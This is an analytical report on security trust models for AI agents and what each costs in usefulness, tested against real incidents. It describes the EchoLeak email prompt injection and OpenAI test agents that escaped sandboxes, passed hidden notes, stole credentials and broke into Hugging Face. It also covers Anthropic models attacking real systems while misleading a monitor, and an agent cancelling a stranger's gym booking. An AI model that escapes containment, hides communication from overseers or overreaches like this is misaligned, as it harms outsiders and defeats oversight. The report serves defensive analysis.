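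One answer is to write a plan with many branches. Foerster and colleagues' plans for operating a computer averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, while CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and 4 branches. With the longer plans, agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. That is impressive for a planner that never sees the screen, but a loss of at least 43% would matter to a company.

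A plan that is too flexible removes the protection. Garby and colleagues describe a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policies, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that had an option for every tool and selected among them based on the file's contents. The attacker's instructions in the file then made the program select a harmful option.

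As a compromise, FIDES lets the agent plan without reading the email for as long as possible, then open it if it has to. After that, its context counts as untrusted and it can no longer take important actions without approval. An invoice agent that had opened the email could still draft a reply or refer the matter to a clerk, but it could not change the ledger alone. This is close to Biba's 1977 variant, except that the agent can postpone the loss of authority until it needs to read the text.

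### When the bad plan comes from the agent

Kolluri and colleagues, like CaMeL's designers, assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy and that only outside data may be hostile. This assumption works for a manipulated agent, because the attack has to arrive in data that the software can label. But a misaligned agent may produce a harmful plan from the clerk's honest request alone.

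Information-flow control would partly stop the agent that has to clear all overdue invoices by Friday and invents a phone call to a supplier. If the agent takes the account number from a years-old email, the number is labeled untrusted and the ledger rejects it. But if the policy accepts such a number once a phone call is on record, the planning model can write "call completed" directly into its program. Those words count as trusted because they derive only from the clerk's request. In a system like RANDORI, the planning model could also endorse the old account number.

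The company can fix the first of these by accepting a call record only from the phone system, and the second by letting only people endorse. With both fixes, the company trusts the planning model less. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the model may be fully cooperating with an attacker. The paper's system, TACIT, makes the agent write its actions in the programming language Scala, and a compiler rejects any program that could send classified data somewhere it shouldn't go. For example, the agent can ask for a summary of secret contracts but can't read the result or post it online. According to Garby and colleagues, TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 AgentDojo attacks across two models. In the exception, an agent quoted a hotel review that happened to contain the attacker's text.

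TACIT would stop a misaligned agent from leaking the ledger, but an agent with permission to pay invoices could still pay the wrong one. TACIT also wouldn't stop an agent that confuses two suppliers with similar names by mistake, since both names come from the company's own trusted records.

A fixed plan does have one advantage against a misaligned agent, because the whole program exists before any of it runs. A clerk or a separate program could check the plan and notice that it records a phone call without making one. This check is realistic for a ten-line program that pays an invoice, but much less so for one with 213 lines and 40 branches.

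## What each model costs in usefulness

Before the invoice agent runs its ten-line plan, someone has to read it, which takes up time the company hoped to save. Other controls have similar costs, which a company can measure in four ways:

- Tasks completed: the share of invoices the agent handles correctly without a person taking over.
- Human time: the minutes people spend approving, checking and finishing the agent's work.
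- Delay: how long an invoice waits, including for a person to answer.
- Rule work: the effort of setting up permissions and policies and keeping them current.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of least privilege should measure wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. It notes that researchers have not yet agreed on criteria.

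Combining security and usefulness in a single score hides which of them a company is giving up. Suppose a company receives 100 fraudulent invoices among its genuine ones. One design stops all 100 frauds and completes 80% of the genuine invoices, while another stops 80 frauds and completes every genuine invoice. Both average 90%, but the first leaves a fifth of the genuine invoices for a clerk to process, and the second pays 20 fraudulent ones.

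*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test for office agents, uses two versions of each request. They differ in one record, which makes the request authorized in only one version. An agent passes only if it does the authorized work and causes no harm in the other version, so an agent that refuses everything fails. The benchmark also scores safety and completed work separately, which helps show why an agent failed.

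### Approving every action

Suppose the invoice agent makes 200 tool calls a day and a clerk must approve each one. At 15 seconds per approval, this takes the clerk 50 minutes a day. Requests also wait while the clerk is away, so an invoice that needs approval at 12:05 is held up for 55 minutes if the clerk is at lunch until 1:00. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) likewise says that users of the company's coding agent can't start a large task and walk away if they must keep approving actions.

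The 50 minutes would be easier to justify if people read what they approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer might approve them too.

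An experiment in the August post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the lower rate, a clerk who had already approved 50 calls would let a harmful one through about 19 times in 20. A careful clerk might do better, since the testers had none of their own work at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting a product that replaces human approval.

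People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far. They took 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per decision.

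The two studies used very different tasks, so the gap between 13.6% and 60% has several possible explanations. One is that Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, while coding agents often show users a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 and automatic approval to 80, with some overlap. Some people accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

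Standing rules can reduce the number of prompts. Yan asked some participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Counting the minutes spent setting rules, they didn't reliably save time either. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

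People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were evidently reading them. The invoice company would probably do better to ask its clerk about two changes of bank details a day than about 200 tool calls.

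### Fewer prompts

An agent can ask for permission less often if it runs in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code. The agent can change files only in approved folders and connect only to approved servers, and it asks a person before going outside those limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. The same reduction would cut the clerk's approvals from 200 a day to 32, and the time spent on them from 50 minutes to 8.

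Some of the time saved goes into writing and maintaining rules. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the wider network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier, a model that reviews each risky action before it runs. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would wrongly block less than one of the invoice agent's 200 calls a day. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent gets the refusal as a tool result and tries another way. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. In the later experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers.

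But the classifier would probably miss the invoice fraud in some cases. To protect it from prompt injection, Anthropic doesn't give it the text that tools return. If the clerk says "update this supplier's bank details from its latest email", the classifier receives the user's instruction and a matching change to the ledger, but not the email, so it can't check whether the account number belongs to the supplier or a thief. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

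### Giving the agent less access

A company can also take away access the agent doesn't need, but it may remove something the agent does need. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what general security restrictions cost coding agents. They gave 12 agents 89 tasks at three levels of restriction, with three attempts at each task per level:

1. The agent had full administrator rights, an open internet connection and permission to change any file.
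2. It ran as an ordinary user, with no other restrictions.
3. It ran as an ordinary user with no way to gain further rights, could reach only a fixed list of websites, and could change files only in a few folders.

At the strictest level, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run than with full access. Completion rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completion rate but the largest cost increase, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase but its completion rate fell by 18 points. A company that looked at only one of these measures could choose the wrong model.

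Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict rules. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. About three-quarters of that drop came at the second level, which took away administrator rights and lowered success to 66.9%. Yet most security teams would consider taking away those rights a basic precaution.

The agents rarely gave up early when they met a restriction. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues studied closely, nearly all the added cost came from building workarounds, such as assembling a blocked tool from its source code. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so clearer instructions might have saved some of this effort. For the invoice agent, a wrong solution could be worse than a timeout. If the agent loses access to the purchase orders, it might guess an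 amount instead of referring the invoice to a clerk.

The losses were fairly predictable from whether each task's reference solution still worked under the strict rules. On the 50 tasks where it did, success fell by only 2 points, which could be chance. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, success fell by almost 16 points. The invoice company could run a similar check before restricting its agent by listing the steps clerks took to process last month's invoices and counting how many the new permissions would block. The study did not measure how many attacks the restrictions would stop.

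Matching an agent's permissions to its work can greatly reduce the loss of usefulness. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 325 simulated tasks with 160 tools. Its system removes tools in a test environment to see whether the agent can still finish, then groups similar tasks into roles, each with a small set of tools. The average number of tools available fell from 45.7 to 9.9, while the success rate fell only from 79.4% to 78.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. A cruder method based on agents' past tool use left them with 21.4 tools on average, but the success rate fell to 64.2%.

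Agents often use tools they could do without, so past use was a poor guide to what they needed. One agent used a general command tool to search logs in 31% of its runs, but when Luo and colleagues removed that tool, it read copies of the logs through a safer tool. Cutting access also reduced the harm from prompt injection. The share of 486 attack cases in which the agent took at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. These results come from older models such as GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues warn that success would fall if new kinds of task arrived and nobody updated the roles. The system also asked a user to confirm extra access in 6.8% of sessions.

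Choosing permissions from a written description of each task is harder. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested two classifiers on 100 tasks at a fictional company. One withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and the other in 11%. Neither met the standard Noyan had set beforehand for a system ready for use, which was fewer than 10% of tasks.

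Noyan's summary measure is the share of an agent's risk-weighted access that a system removes. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions removed 28%, and adding the first classifier raised this to 84%. The measure also counts permissions the classifier removed by mistake, so a system that removed everything would score 100%. Noyan therefore advises reading it together with the share of tasks that lost a necessary permission.

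### Keeping agents to low-risk work

The six-agency guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That limit avoids many of these trade-offs but rules out most of the invoice agent's job.

None of the agencies estimates how much less useful the advice makes agents, but an invented example gives a rough idea. Suppose a clerk processes 40 invoices a day and spends six minutes on each, for a total of four hours. An agent that only sorts incoming email might save one minute per invoice, while one that also pays routine invoices might save five. Following the low-risk rule would mean using the first agent, which would save the clerk 160 fewer minutes a day. The advantage is that this agent, if manipulated, could misfile an email but couldn't send anyone money.

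The same document recommends expanding an agent's autonomy in stages and requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. The second recommendation would have little use if agents never did high-stakes work. The advice is probably best read as saying that an organisation should start with low-risk tasks and that people, not the agent, should decide when to go further.

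The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents. Ordinary software could pay every invoice that exactly matches an approved order and a known account, which might be most of them. The agent would handle only the exceptions, such as disputed amounts and new bank details. Judgement is most useful in those cases, but fraud is also most likely in them.

*Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, from the Unit 42 team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, takes the opposite approach and looks for the minimum controls a company can apply without seriously undermining its return on investment. It predicts that companies will tolerate more risk because of the efficiency gains from agents. It gives no figures for those gains either, so a company has to estimate both the gains and the risks itself.

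### The costs of each model

Under the insider model, the agent keeps broad access, so missing permissions rarely stop it from completing a task. In return, the company has to monitor the agent and bear losses that it discovers late. Following up alarms may be manageable, as with the 18 hours of phone calls for 10,000 changes of bank details. Reading the logs may be harder. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents produce very large and often repetitive records. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends partly on how much time they have and how tired they are. Unit 42 predicts that suspicious behaviour by a trusted agent will go unnoticed until something breaks, which is plausible but not a measured result.

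Isolating an agent can also make it harder to monitor. Anthropic ran Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This limited what the agent could reach, but prevented customers' security software from monitoring it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring.

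Zero trust requires more work on rules and refuses more legitimate requests. The refusals have been measured better than the extra work. Noyan's classifiers withheld a necessary permission in 11% or 21% of tasks. Noyan also tested fixed rules that forbid certain combinations of permissions, as a fallback in case the classifier failed. These rules blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments.

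Even perfect information about a task may not settle which permissions to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office products, about 30 to 33% of tasks could be done with more than one minimal set of permissions, each allowing different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. For example, an invoice agent might be able to find a purchase order by reading either a mailbox or a shared folder. Each option exposes different documents, so someone has to choose. The study did not measure how many hours these choices take.

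An agent secured as an outside client can't do tasks that its API doesn't support. The seven impossible coding tasks are the closest measured example, because those restrictions also applied regardless of the agent's reasons. CaMeL's fixed plans also prevented some tasks, though fewer with newer language models. For the invoice agent, the loss depends on how many suppliers ask for something unusual and how quickly a clerk can handle the requests it refers. The company's developers also have to decide whether to add an operation to the API each time a new kind of request becomes common.

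The main drawback of the distinct-principal model is that it needs new infrastructure. Besides separate keys and a registry of agents, the Australian Signals Directorate wants both sides to authenticate on every call between agents and services, and it wants organisations to compare the registry regularly with the agents actually running. A large company may already have most of the necessary software, but a small one may have to buy it and hire someone to run it. The checks can be fast. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, all the defences together added less than a thousandth of a second per request. No study discussed here measures the cost of installing and maintaining such a system.

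A company that gives an agent a separate identity must also decide what permissions the agent gets. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa explain why this is difficult for a general-purpose agent. In their example, a coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project, but its access token covers about 40 tools in every project its user can reach. A narrower token would be safer, but the assistant's next task might be to fix the code, which requires write access.

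Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a small set of permissions and letting it borrow more for a limited time, using a budget that refills gradually. More powerful permissions would use more of the budget, and the agent would see how much before choosing how to do a task. This might reduce approvals without leaving the agent with broad access all day. But they have not yet tested how well it works, and someone would still have to decide how much of the budget each permission uses.

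| Model | Tasks completed | Human time | Delay | Rule work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Few lost, because access stays broad (argued) | Reading logs and following up alarms (argued) | Little before an action, but harm may surface late (argued) | Light, because permissions are broad (argued) |
| Zero trust | 11% or 21% of tasks lacked a necessary permission (measured on a fictional company's tasks) | Confirming extra access in 6.8% of sessions (measured in simulated tasks) | Waiting for someone to approve exceptions (argued) | Writing policies and choosing between permission sets (argued) |
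| Outside client | 7 of 89 tasks impossible, and 7 to 18 points lower success overall (measured for restricted coding agents) | Handling referred cases (argued) | Successful runs took 13% longer (measured for restricted coding agents) | Adding operations as new tasks appear (argued) |
| Distinct principal | Little direct effect (argued) | Answering for each agent as its sponsor (argued) | Under a thousandth of a second per request (measured in a simulation) | Issuing keys and maintaining a registry (argued) |

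Approving every action would add human time and delay to any of these models.

### Whether firmer limits allow more autonomy

Limits can also make an agent more useful, although the table lists them as a drawback. If a company knows that the worst possible outcome is tolerable, it can let the agent work without approving each step. Anthropic argues that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight", and its best evidence among the figures it gives is the 84% reduction in prompts. That figure shows that people were interrupted less often, but it doesn't measure whether agents completed more work.

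Anthropic also reports that customers on its business plans who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning. These customers may already have been the heaviest users of agents, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. The results show that unattended work can be valuable, but not that firm limits are enough to make it safe, because auto mode relies on a classifier's judgement.

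The argument works well for routine invoices. With the three-operation API, the agent can pay only suppliers on file and can't edit their bank details, so the company could let it work overnight without approvals. If it refers four of its 40 daily invoices to a clerk and each takes five minutes, the company gives up 10% of automatic completions, but the clerk spends 20 minutes a day instead of 50. The argument is much weaker for an agent whose job is to change bank details, because any limit that lets it do the job also lets it take the most harmful action.

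An unattended agent can also waste a lot of money when it meets a limit. Davidovich and colleagues' agents usually kept trying until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer, and nobody would be watching the invoice agent at 3 a.m. to stop it. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Under a similar rule, the invoice agent could set an invoice aside for the clerk after the third refusal and move on to the next one.

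## Four real cases tested against each model

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test kept trying until they had broken into another company. Those agents were misaligned; the other cases involve stolen, manipulated and overreaching agents. None of the cases cleanly tested a single trust model, so most judgements about how a trust model would have performed are inferences. But several of the organisations had individual controls in place, and there are records of how those performed.

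### Stolen tokens: Salesloft Drift

Drift, a product of the software company Salesloft, powers the AI chatbot on many corporate websites. It connects to other systems that Salesloft's customers use, such as Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Each connection relies on an OAuth token.

According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, thieves had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. From August 8 to at least August 18, the thieves used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. CyberInsider reports that they ran queries with valid credentials, exported customer accounts and support cases, and searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*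 reports that up to 700 customers were affected.

On August 20, Salesloft told customers that it had found a security issue and asked them to reconnect Drift, which would cancel the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft did not tell them then that anyone had stolen tokens. Google disclosed the theft on August 26 and added that the thieves had not used any flaw in Salesforce.

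The thieves sent their requests straight to Salesforce, bypassing the chatbot's language model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped the theft.

Zero trust is designed for this kind of theft. The thieves had the tokens by the end of June and were using them in August, so the stolen access lasted at least five weeks. Shorter access token lifetimes alone would not have stopped them. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that they also took refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Tying the tokens to a private key would have worked better, unless the thieves had found the key on the same platform. Salesforce customers could also have accepted Drift's token only from Salesloft's own servers.

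Under the outside-client model, a customer would have let Drift perform only a few operations, such as adding a new sales enquiry or looking up one account. The thieves could still have misused those operations, but not exported every support case. How much less useful the chatbot would have been depends on what each customer wanted it to do.

An insider program would have had about ten days to notice the exports. The thieves deleted records of their queries to hide their activity, but the logs survived, according to TheNote's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a summary of Google's advisory. A chatbot that suddenly exports whole tables should stand out, though less so at a company where Drift routinely moved a lot of data.

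Drift already met part of the distinct-principal model, because its tokens belonged to the application and not to an employee. This did not prevent the theft, but it simplified the response. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace. They could do this without locking out any staff. Revoking the tokens could not recover the data, and any password the thieves had found in a support case still worked until its owner changed it.

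### A manipulated assistant: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and documents. According to Willison (2025), the security company Aim reported a flaw in it to Microsoft in January 2025. The flaw became known as EchoLeak and is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

An attacker could exploit it by sending an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question about work, it could retrieve the email along with other material and follow the instructions. It would then put private data in the address of a link or image, which would send the data to the attacker.

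Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. Aim published its findings in June. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to act. The record published by GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that also lists exploitation as "none". Researchers demonstrated the flaw, but there are no known victims. Microsoft was well placed to look for misuse because it runs the servers, though a successful leak might have looked much like an ordinary answer.

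Copilot had valid access throughout, because it read documents for an employee who was entitled to read them. A zero-trust engine that checked the employee, the device and the document would have approved each step. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot was built to follow strict permission rules, and that the attack got around them by changing how Copilot interpreted a request.

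A separate identity for Copilot would have made the logs clearer but would not have prevented the leak. The employee and Copilot could both read the documents, and answering the question might well have required reading them. The documents would therefore have fallen within the permissions set for the employee, for Copilot and for the task.

Insider controls would have done little better, because a single answer can leak a document and an alarm raised afterwards can't undo the leak. Vetting is the exception, since Aim found the flaw by testing the product before any attacker is known to have used it. Few of Microsoft's customers could have done that testing themselves.

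Willison attributes the flaw to a combination he calls the lethal trifecta, which closely matches the three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two. The outside-client model could remove one of them, the way to send data out. If Copilot's answers could not contain outside links or load outside images, the data could not have left through them. A list of approved websites would be weaker, because an approved site might pass data on to someone else. Employees would also lose some links they wanted.

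Aim's researchers argued that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to affect privileged data. This is an information-flow rule, much like Biba's from 1977. A company could add it to any of the four models, but none includes it automatically.

### Break-ins by models under test

OpenAI's agents were taking a test of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. Some ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and others on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes and were supposed to get software packages through Artifactory, a program inside OpenAI's network. Many of them shared a single credential for it. OpenAI gives this timeline in its technical report:

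- In May, agents whose training tasks required files they couldn't reach began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. By May 26, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet.
- On June 26, agents in a security test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. An alarm the next day led staff to the notes, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 5, after an outage, staff found the takeover and shut Artifactory down. Over two days they blocked the flaw and removed the shared credential from new work. Testing resumed on July 7.
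- From July 8, agents passed notes in a new way and used a different flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.
- Between July 10 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test. They used passwords or tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online, along with flaws in the site's own systems.
- On July 19, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its network. It alerted Hugging Face the next day.

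The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a security monitoring tool's sensors, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In Scientific American, the computer scientist Alan Woodward rejects the idea that the agent was "running amok". That seems right, because the agents were still trying to pass the test they had been given, although they were misaligned in how they went about it.

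Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of them, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, adds a fourth. In each, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were off limits.

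Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task. This last case supports giving agents a way to abandon impossible work.

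These could have been honest mistakes, and in July Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures, but it changed its view after further experiments. When researchers reran parts of Mythos 5's work with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Better information would therefore not have prevented much of the harm, which points to misalignment. The evidence on Opus 4.7 is more mixed. It identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

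Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to make strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. The same caution applies to any company that reads an agent's reasoning to find out why it changed a supplier's bank details.

### How the testers' controls performed

OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its response. Alarms went off on June 27 and July 5, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the agents' notes were. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), staff dealing with the outage wiped the first message board without knowing it existed, and the agents found another way to communicate within two days. An insider program needs someone with the authority and information to stop the work when an alarm goes off.

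Anthropic's monitoring missed its incidents when they happened, and one from January came to light only in August. When Anthropic later tested newer monitors on the records, its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely. A monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that the internet was simulated. Companies should probably put more weight on what an agent does than on how it explains its actions.

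Artifactory was already the kind of narrow interface that the outside-client model recommends. Agents could request packages through it without contacting the internet themselves. In May they made it a confused deputy by getting it to fetch things from places they couldn't reach. A narrow interface protects a company only if the software behind it is sound, and these agents were unusually good at finding flaws.

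Zero trust would have forbidden the shared credential. The agents used it to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw, and later as a starting point for gaining administrator rights. Separate credentials would have made both harder. With separate identities, staff could also have found out sooner which agents were writing the notes and cut off only those agents. But the agents escaped again within days of OpenAI removing the shared credential from new work, so better credentials might only have delayed them.

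Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This simple remedy isn't always available. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was supposed to have internet access and took unauthorised actions online.

### An insider to the tester, a stranger to the victim

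Suppose the invoice agent can't find an invoice. It comes across a supplier's password in an old email and logs in to the supplier's billing site to look there. The company sees its own agent doing its job, but the supplier sees one of its users logging in and doesn't know that the visitor is a stranger.

The agents in the OpenAI test were in the same position. They were insiders to OpenAI, which ran them and gave them credentials, but strangers to Hugging Face, which had never given them access. For a time, Hugging Face's servers may have treated them as the customers whose credentials they had stolen.

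An agent is therefore an insider or a stranger only in relation to the owner of a particular system, and it can be an insider to one owner and a stranger to another at the same time. Each owner has to choose controls it can apply. OpenAI could read the prompts, watch the tool calls and stop the test. Hugging Face could do none of this, and vetting or monitoring its own staff would not have helped. It could only check requests, limit what they could do and repair flaws in its own systems.

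This division leaves a gap on the tester's side. Gardner and colleagues' definition counts only harm to the agent's own organisation, so an insider program built on it would cover the 956 secrets read inside OpenAI but not the break-in at Hugging Face. A company that runs capable agents should also count harm to outsiders, because it may be the only party able to stop an agent before the agent reaches them.

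Agent identities would have given the victims little protection. The agents presented other people's credentials to Hugging Face, and Mythos 5 registered with PyPI using a disposable email address. An agent that has escaped from its sandbox, or doesn't believe the website is real, has no particular reason to identify itself. Key-bound tokens would have helped Hugging Face more, because the exposed credentials would have been useless without their keys. But the agents might then have opened their own accounts, and the flaws in Hugging Face's servers would have remained.

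### An overreaching assistant: the gym booking

An Australian man who works for an AI company asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found that it could reserve classes months ahead, beyond the period the gym allowed, and did so. He then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the top of the list, which moved him from fourth place to third.

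SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, dates these events to April 2026, but they became widely known only in August, when the Australian broadcaster ABC reported them. The story relies heavily on the account of the user, who spoke to ABC but declined a BBC interview and has deleted his blog post about it. The agent apparently used his ordinary customer access.

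The booking system was at fault because it lacked object-level authorization and did not enforce the gym's limit on advance bookings. Any customer with some technical skill could have done the same. The gym would have needed to fix these flaws even if AI agents did not exist.

That doesn't excuse the agent. It knew the reservation belonged to someone else, and it tried the cancellation on a real person without knowing whether it could be undone. When the user asked it to restore the stranger's place, it couldn't. According to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the agent apologised and said it should have used a "dry-run approach". It may have expected the system to refuse, which would make the cancellation a careless mistake, or it may have been willing to take the stranger's place, which would make the agent misaligned. Its apology doesn't show which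 is true, for the same reason that Mythos 5's written reasoning didn't show what that model believed.

The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), treats the case as an example of the risk of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal through a loophole its user didn't intend. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted by PBS, says agents may be going rogue when they take actions their instructions didn't explicitly outline. Agents are meant to choose steps that their instructions don't list, so that description is too broad to assign fault. Fault depends more on whether the user would have approved the step if asked. He probably wouldn't have, since he tried to reverse it and had the agent write a report for the gym about the flaw. But when he asked the agent about the waiting list, he already knew it had got around one of the gym's rules.

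So both the agent and the booking system were at fault, and fixing either could have saved the stranger's place. Fixing the booking system is more dependable, because a server that checks who owns each reservation protects customers from any agent, however badly it behaves. Legal responsibility is less clear. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, points out that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. That leaves the user, the gym, Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers as the parties who could be liable.

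The outside-client model's checks on the server would have stopped both actions. Zero trust would have stopped them only if its rules covered who owned the reservation, because the customer's identity and device would have passed its checks. The distinct-principal model has a similar weakness because it limits an agent to its user's permissions, and this booking system in effect let any customer cancel any reservation, so the agent could too.

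The user's supervision was the nearest equivalent to an insider control. ASD recommends that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services. A prompt reading "Remove another customer from the waiting list?" would probably have been enough to stop the removal, but the user might have quickly approved one that showed only a reservation number.

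### The cases and models compared

In the grid, "documented" means the record of the case shows a control of this kind working or failing, and "inferred" means the verdict depends on how the control would probably have worked. The Hugging Face break-in has a separate row for the victim because the victim could not use the testers' controls.

| Case | Insider | Zero trust | Outside client | Distinct principal |
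|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift (stolen) | Limited, if someone had noticed the exports (inferred) | Stopped, if tokens were tied to a key the thieves lacked (inferred) | Limited to a few operations (inferred) | Missed the theft, but made revocation simpler (documented) |
| EchoLeak (manipulated) | Missed, except through testing in advance (inferred) | Missed, because permission rules did not help (documented) | Stopped, if answers could not send data out (inferred) | Missed (inferred) |
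| OpenAI's test, at OpenAI (misaligned) | Raised alarms but did not stop the agents (documented) | Limited or delayed (inferred) | Failed, because agents exploited the narrow interface (documented) | Limited, by showing which agents to cut off (inferred) |
| OpenAI's test, at Hugging Face (misaligned) | Did not apply to an outsider (inferred) | Limited, by making exposed credentials useless (inferred) | Failed, because of flaws in the servers (documented) | Missed (inferred) |
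| Anthropic's tests, at Anthropic (misaligned) | Missed at the time; newer monitors caught most of it in retests (documented) | Limited, if rules covered outgoing connections (inferred) | Stopped, if there had been no open route to the internet (inferred) | Missed (inferred) |
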